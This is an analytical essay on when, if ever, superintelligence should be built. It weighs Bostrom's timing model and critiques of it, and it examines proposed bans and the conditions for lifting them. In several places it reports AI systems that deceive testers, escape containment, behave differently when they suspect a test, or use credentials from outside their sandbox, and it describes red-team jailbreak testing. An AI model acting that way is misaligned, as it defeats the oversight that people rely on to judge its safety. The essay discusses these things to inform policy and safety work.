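A longtermist with the same figures would wait far longer than the eight months that the person-affecting calculation gives. If the future could last a billion years, a year's delay loses one billionth of it, and waiting remains worthwhile for about 160 years. That assumes research keeps cutting the risk by a tenth every year and nothing else destroys civilisation first. If other dangers, such as war or engineered pandemics, carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the best delay falls to about 29 years.

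Bostrom tests three refinements. Caring less about distant years lengthens most of the delays, while assuming that life after superintelligence would be twice as good shortens them. Aversion to gambling with one's life lengthens them again. With all three included, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 8.4 years, by which time the risk is about 21%.

Another version of the argument matters more for the design of a ban. Bostrom favors developing AGI quickly and then deploying it slowly, because he expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI is built, when developers can study the real system and use it to help with the work. He supposes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next year, then more slowly. On these assumptions, if AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50%, the best pause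 after it arrives is 1.3 years.

Most of the proposed bans would stop developers before they had a finished system to study. Bostrom's preference for a later pause, once the system is built, depends on rates he chose for illustration and on developers being able to contain the system while they study it. If the system could deceive its testers or escape, the productive first months of the pause would also be the most dangerous.

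Bostrom writes that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy. In the discussion under the version on the forum LessWrong, he adds that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is the correct one. Jack Clark (2026) summarised the paper in *Import AI 445* under a heading that omits these caveats, "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

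### Whose interests count

A common objection to *Astronomical Waste* is that failing to create people wrongs nobody, because those people never exist. If that is right, a permanent ban loses far less than Bostrom's huge estimates imply.

But if nobody has a claim to be born, extinction is also a much smaller loss. Bostrom considered this view in 2003 and noted that, if it is right, extinction is bad mainly because it would cut short the lives of people already here, by an average of perhaps 40 years each. He concluded that anyone who holds this view should put more weight on speed, since people alive today benefit from new technology only if it arrives before they die. The objection alone is therefore a poor defence of a permanent ban. A defender also needs to say that humanity's survival matters even if nobody has a claim to be born.

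In the discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. A count of life-years leaves out these wishes. Bostrom replied that love of children favours delay while love of ageing parents favours speed, and his paper suggests that the two might roughly cancel out. He left the wish that the world not end for a separate analysis, which he has not promised to write.

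Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was harsher, comparing the person-affecting stance to that of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others to avoid it. Under that stance, he argued, any earlier generation should have staked everything on a remote chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future. That is true, but governments still give future people some weight, and the model gives them none.

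Giving even a little weight to future generations changes the result. Another commenter reran the model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. Those people could still expect to live 1,008 years. This is probably the most damaging reply to the paper, because it uses all of Bostrom's assumptions about medicine and risk.

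### Narrower AI and consent

Less general systems might deliver many of the same benefits, as Aguirre hopes his tool AI would, and this would raise *v* in the formula. If specialised medical AI increased remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 400, the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest model would fall from 97% to 71%.

Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would be no worse for them than a wait of under ten years is now. A critic on LessWrong complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models safety research in great detail. Bostrom said in the discussion that progress on longevity has been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as another reason to pause as late as possible. It could equally be a reason to use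 more of today's AI for research on ageing and delay superintelligence.

Launching a superintelligence also differs from surgery in that a patient can refuse an operation. A failed launch would kill people who had voted against it, along with children too young to vote. Kulveit raised this point, and Bostrom replied that his analysis can inform the choice whoever makes it, though his reply doesn't give anyone the right to make it.

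A permanent ban would also override the wishes of people who want superintelligence built. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and somebody with a terminal illness might gladly take a risk that a healthy 25-year-old would refuse. Still, most people think that killing is worse than failing to rescue, and on that view it is worse to risk people's lives by building superintelligence than to deny them its benefits by banning it.

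Bostrom has appealed to a similar distinction. A commenter observed that, under his simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that he never meant the figure as an acceptable risk, and that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. But a developer who launches a system that will probably kill everyone is doing more than allowing progress.

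If taking the gamble on superintelligence requires everyone's consent, the ban is permanent in practice, because somebody will always refuse. If a majority is enough, requiring public support before lifting the ban answers much of the objection, at least for adults now alive.

### Whether a temporary ban would become permanent

Bostrom worries that a moratorium presented as brief could become "a de facto permaban". He compares it to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. Each time a launch date arrives, people think "not today". The decision-makers may also always be people who are neither very old nor very ill, and who therefore have less to lose personally by waiting. He expects competition between countries to prevent endless delay in most cases. The danger is greatest under a strictly enforced global ban, because development could not continue anywhere else.

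A ban could become permanent even if its drafters don't intend it to. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to want superintelligence eventually. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replied that a realistic pause would end when the world agreed to end it, either because the technology was safe or because people had decided to accept the risk. That doesn't really answer the worry that a world used to the ban might never agree to end it.

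Another commenter made a better reply, doubting that any political order could suppress superintelligence for very long before collapsing. To a longtermist, a century-long ban would use up a negligible part of a billion-year future. The ban would have to last ten million years to use up even 1% of it.

An overrun is much more serious for people alive today. At the death rates in Bostrom's model, about 71% of them would be dead after 50 years. People who care mainly about the present generation should therefore worry that a temporary ban will last too long, but this risk gives longtermists little reason to oppose a conditional ban unless they think the regime enforcing it could last almost forever.

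## What would have to be true before a ban is lifted

A ban is less likely to outlast its purpose if its drafters say in advance what would end it. Several groups that want to ban superintelligence have tried to do this, but their conditions for lifting the ban are much vaguer than their restrictions.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI has published the most detailed plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the Sanders-Casar pause would begin. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because they would make the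 cap less effective. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues want the treaty to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and they suggest four conditions for lifting it. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving the problems they take on. There would need to be an established consensus that methods for aligning a superintelligence work. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology. Finally, a cautious, globally monitored project would need to carry out the development. Governments might add other conditions, for example on unemployment or the concentration of power.

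These four conditions appear only in the commentary, not in the draft's articles on revision and duration. The legal text describes a permanent ban, since the treaty is "of unlimited duration". A conference would review the treaty every three years, but amending it takes consensus in an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The Council must consider amendments that other members recommend, but it can reject them. Washington and Beijing could therefore lift the ban with none of the conditions met, or keep it after all four were. Scher and colleagues foresee one such case, in which leaders come to fear a rival's secret project more than they fear building superintelligence themselves.

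Withdrawing from the agreement would be a poor way for a single country to resume development. It could leave on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After it left, other countries could still sabotage or bomb any project heading for superintelligence.

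Scher and colleagues think the halt may need to last decades, because alignment is probably difficult and it is hard to be confident that a proposed solution works. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short. Even if alignment is easy, they expect governments to need years to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power. They also doubt that AI could speed things up by doing the alignment research, because early AGI might not be capable enough, and a system that was capable enough might already be misaligned. This is a good argument for a treaty that can last for decades if necessary, but a weaker one for predicting that the work will take that long, since nobody knows how hard the problem is.

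### ControlAI and PauseAI

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, begins with laws and institutions strong enough to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, ControlAI founder Miotti calls the figure a "forcing function" that makes policymakers ask whether a set of measures would hold for 20 years, instead of whether it would help a bit. He adds that governments are slow, and that new institutions and a new science take a long time to build.

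The plan's measures should hold for at least 20 years, a minimum that is easy to mistake for an expiry date. The next step is an international oversight system that can survive rivalry between countries, which could be built during those 20 years if things go well. The last phase is the development of "transformative AI" under human control, which Miotti distinguishes from superintelligence. The plan may therefore never lift the ban on superintelligence, although people often class it as time-limited.

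For transformative AI, *A Narrow Path* calls for a science of measuring intelligence. Miotti compares this to temperature, which nobody could measure properly until a few centuries ago. Developers today know that more computing power produces a more capable model, but they can't predict how much it will take for a model to program as well as a professional or manipulate people. Outsiders could check progress fairly easily by comparing forecasts made before training with what the finished model can do. Meeting this condition would not show whether the model has good goals.

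PauseAI's condition is stricter, at least as written. PauseAI (2024) would forbid the training of general models more powerful than GPT-4 unless "their safety can be guaranteed", and would forbid it permanently if alignment proved unsolvable. PauseAI's *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong. How to Mitigate the Risks?* says development should resume once "provably safe AI becomes possible", and offers this as an answer to Bostrom's worry about pausing for too long. That answer works only if somebody can meet the condition. Read literally, the condition requires a proof of safety, which Yampolskiy thinks nobody can supply. A 2026 appeal for funds by PauseAI says instead that people should not build superintelligence "until or unless" they know how to keep it safe and under control. This condition is weaker, since people can know how to keep something safe without being able to guarantee its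 safety.

PauseAI also requires strong democratic control, because it considers a superintelligence too powerful for any one company or country. It doesn't propose a single international project either, since that would create a single point of failure. It leaves the question of who should control a superintelligence to multilateral talks after the pause has begun.

### What could show that safety is solved

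All these plans need someone to recognise when safety has been solved. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a study of how such agreements might end, collects several kinds of evidence that a treaty could require.

A formal proof would be the strongest evidence of safety. Finke describes a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to extract the algorithm that a neural network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and attach a proof that the code meets a stated safety requirement. A computer would check the proof before running the code. Such a proof covers every input within its scope, including those no tester has thought of. But it shows only that the code meets the stated requirement, so the lack of an exact definition of safety remains an obstacle.

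Proofs about ordinary software are becoming much easier to produce. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its Claude model had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. But the extraction step is still missing for large neural networks.

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's internal workings. Chris Olah and others hope to list all the "features", the distinct concepts with which a network computes, and to explain its outputs in terms of them. A complete explanation might reveal that a well-behaved model was planning to deceive its operators, which watching its behaviour could not reliably do. But a list that leaves out even a few features could miss the ones involved in deception. Finke notes that there is no agreed, precise version of the goal of complete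 explanation that a treaty could adopt. Scher and colleagues add that researchers can identify some features today but can't say with certainty why a model made a particular choice.

Developers can also pay people to attack a system. Finke's example is *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 study in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to give harmful answers to ten questions. None succeeded on all ten, though many succeeded on some. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

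Even if all 3,000 hours had passed without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as one failure per 1,000 hours, at the usual 95% confidence level and assuming a constant average rate. A system that people use for a million hours a day could then fail a thousand times a day. Attacks of this kind also measure whether outsiders can misuse a system, not what the system would do on its own. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models often suspect they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

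MIRI's first condition is a long record of success, which would show that alignment methods had kept working as models changed. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newest model used files or credentials from outside its test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but it covers only two models and is still far from a years-long record of success.

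A record on weaker systems may also not carry over to stronger ones. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Their treaty makes this worse, because a ban that works keeps researchers from building the stronger systems needed to extend the record. PauseAI would allow some larger training runs if an international agency approved them. That would help if the agency could tell in advance which runs were safe.

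That leaves expert judgement, which would have to weigh all the other evidence. Finke imagines a council that estimates, for example, the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. This is the right question, but nobody could check the answer. Alternatively, governments could give the council a list of specific technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and lift the ban once researchers had solved them. The council could check the solutions, but someone would first have to be sure that the list was complete. Finke expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts today would produce contradictory answers and no clear majority.

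### The trade-off between accuracy and verifiability

Finke's study rates seven ways of ending or relaxing an agreement. Finke calls a lifting condition accurate if it is met only when the risks have been dealt with, and verifiable if everyone can tell when it has been met. Conditions that are better in one respect are usually worse in the other. For example, everyone can tell when a fixed end date has arrived, but its arrival doesn't show that the risks have been dealt with. Finke also asks whether a condition leaves governments enough sovereignty, meaning the freedom to change their minds, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent.

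| Way of ending the agreement | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| One country withdraws in an emergency | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A period with no harm from AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Joint worldwide project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
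| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's readiness for advanced AI. It is the only condition rated high for accuracy, but it is not rated high for verifiability. Some of the other ratings look generous. For example, Finke rates the absence of incidents medium for accuracy, while warning that a period without incidents under a ban may be weak evidence of what would happen without one. Incident counts also depend heavily on how people behave. Malicious actors caused 211 of 370 incidents that the AI Risk Repository recorded in 2025.

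Past treaties offer little guidance on when to lift a ban. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that sets criteria for ending the entire treaty. Most instead set out how a dissatisfied country may leave. This is perhaps unsurprising, since countries did not sign the Biological Weapons Convention hoping that biological weapons would one day be safe to build. A conditional ban on superintelligence is unusual because it is meant to end once the prohibited technology can be built safely.

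A treaty's stated length has also been a bad guide to how long it lasts. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date, and the United States left it in 2002. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

Even if a treaty says nothing about how it ends, Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the parties terminate it at any time if they all consent. A single country generally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. There is a narrow exception for fundamental changes that nobody foresaw. Finke finds it hard to predict which changes would qualify, but suggests that one likely case is a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members in AI.

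Even a permanent ban made by treaty could end whenever every member wanted it to. Writing down a condition for lifting the ban mainly changes the debate before then. A government that wants to keep the ban at least has to explain why the condition has not been met, instead of simply refusing to lift it.

Finke recommends a compromise in which restrictions would apply at once for five years while a new organisation drafted the conditions for lifting them. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The proposal is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed mainly to research and agreed binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke's proposal would reverse that order by setting the limits first and the conditions for relaxing them afterwards.

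Under Finke's proposal, if governments could not agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. This gives a lot of power to any government that wants the ban to lapse, because it could reject every draft and then refuse the extension. MIRI's treaty gives the advantage to whichever of the two great powers wants the ban to continue. Finke would also let a country withdraw on four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading AI data centre, whereas MIRI would require 12 months.

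### Who decides, and who might cheat

Whatever the condition, some people will have strong reasons to want it met and others to want it to fail. Finke expects companies with money at stake to try to satisfy the wording of a condition whether or not that makes AI safer. If the condition were an adversarial test, they would train their models to pass it. Opponents of lifting the ban could manipulate the condition too. If the ban ended after some years without serious incidents, they could cause one. And if a global project had to include a particular country, that country could keep the ban in force by refusing to join. Secret tests would be harder for companies to game, but other governments would find it harder to trust the results.

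The policy writer Dean Ball objected that the Statement on Superintelligence was too vague to implement and that a ban would lead to a state monopoly on superintelligence. If private companies are banned from building it and somebody must eventually show that it is safe, governments are the obvious candidates to build it, and they would then have superintelligence as well as armies and police.

Scher and colleagues answer a similar worry about authoritarianism by arguing that, without a treaty, a private company would probably build superintelligence first, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. A halt, they argue, would give the rest of the world time to set up something better. This reply is strong if the time is well used. But their fourth condition for lifting the halt is a globally monitored development project. Finke discusses the same idea and assumes that everyone outside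 the project would remain under the original restrictions. This is close to what Ball predicted, but with a group of governments instead of one. Finke also warns that the project could become powerful compared with any single member state, which might make governments reluctant to create it.

Ball's objection is about how a ban ends, so it is strongest against people who want governments to build superintelligence together afterwards. ControlAI and supporters of a permanent ban can answer it more easily, because neither plans for superintelligence to be built later.

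### Limits raised in steps

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a middle course between a ban and an unrestricted race. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), AI companies would agree on a limit to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding that limit, and would then face the next one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, so under their plan it might never be built.

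Raising limits gradually would give researchers a slightly stronger system at each step on which to test their methods, which MIRI's treaty would not. It would also avoid a sudden jump at the end of a long ban. Nora Belrose, a critic quoted by PauseAI, calculated that if the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every two and a half years, it will be 16 times as great after ten years and 256 times as great after twenty. If governments lifted the ban all at once, developers could immediately use all of that power for training. PauseAI would restrict hardware progress as well, but Finke's gradual increases in the compute cap would deal with part of the problem more easily.

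Altman and Brockman disagree with MIRI mainly about where to stop first. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so a company might pass that level before reaching its next limit. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains one. Altman and Brockman's plan therefore depends on taking small steps and measuring capability well.

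OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as the measure. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A company at its limit could use this to keep making its model more capable without lowering its perplexity.

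Even with a better measure, someone would have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. If the companies judge this themselves, the decision rests with the people who stand to gain the most from moving to the next step.
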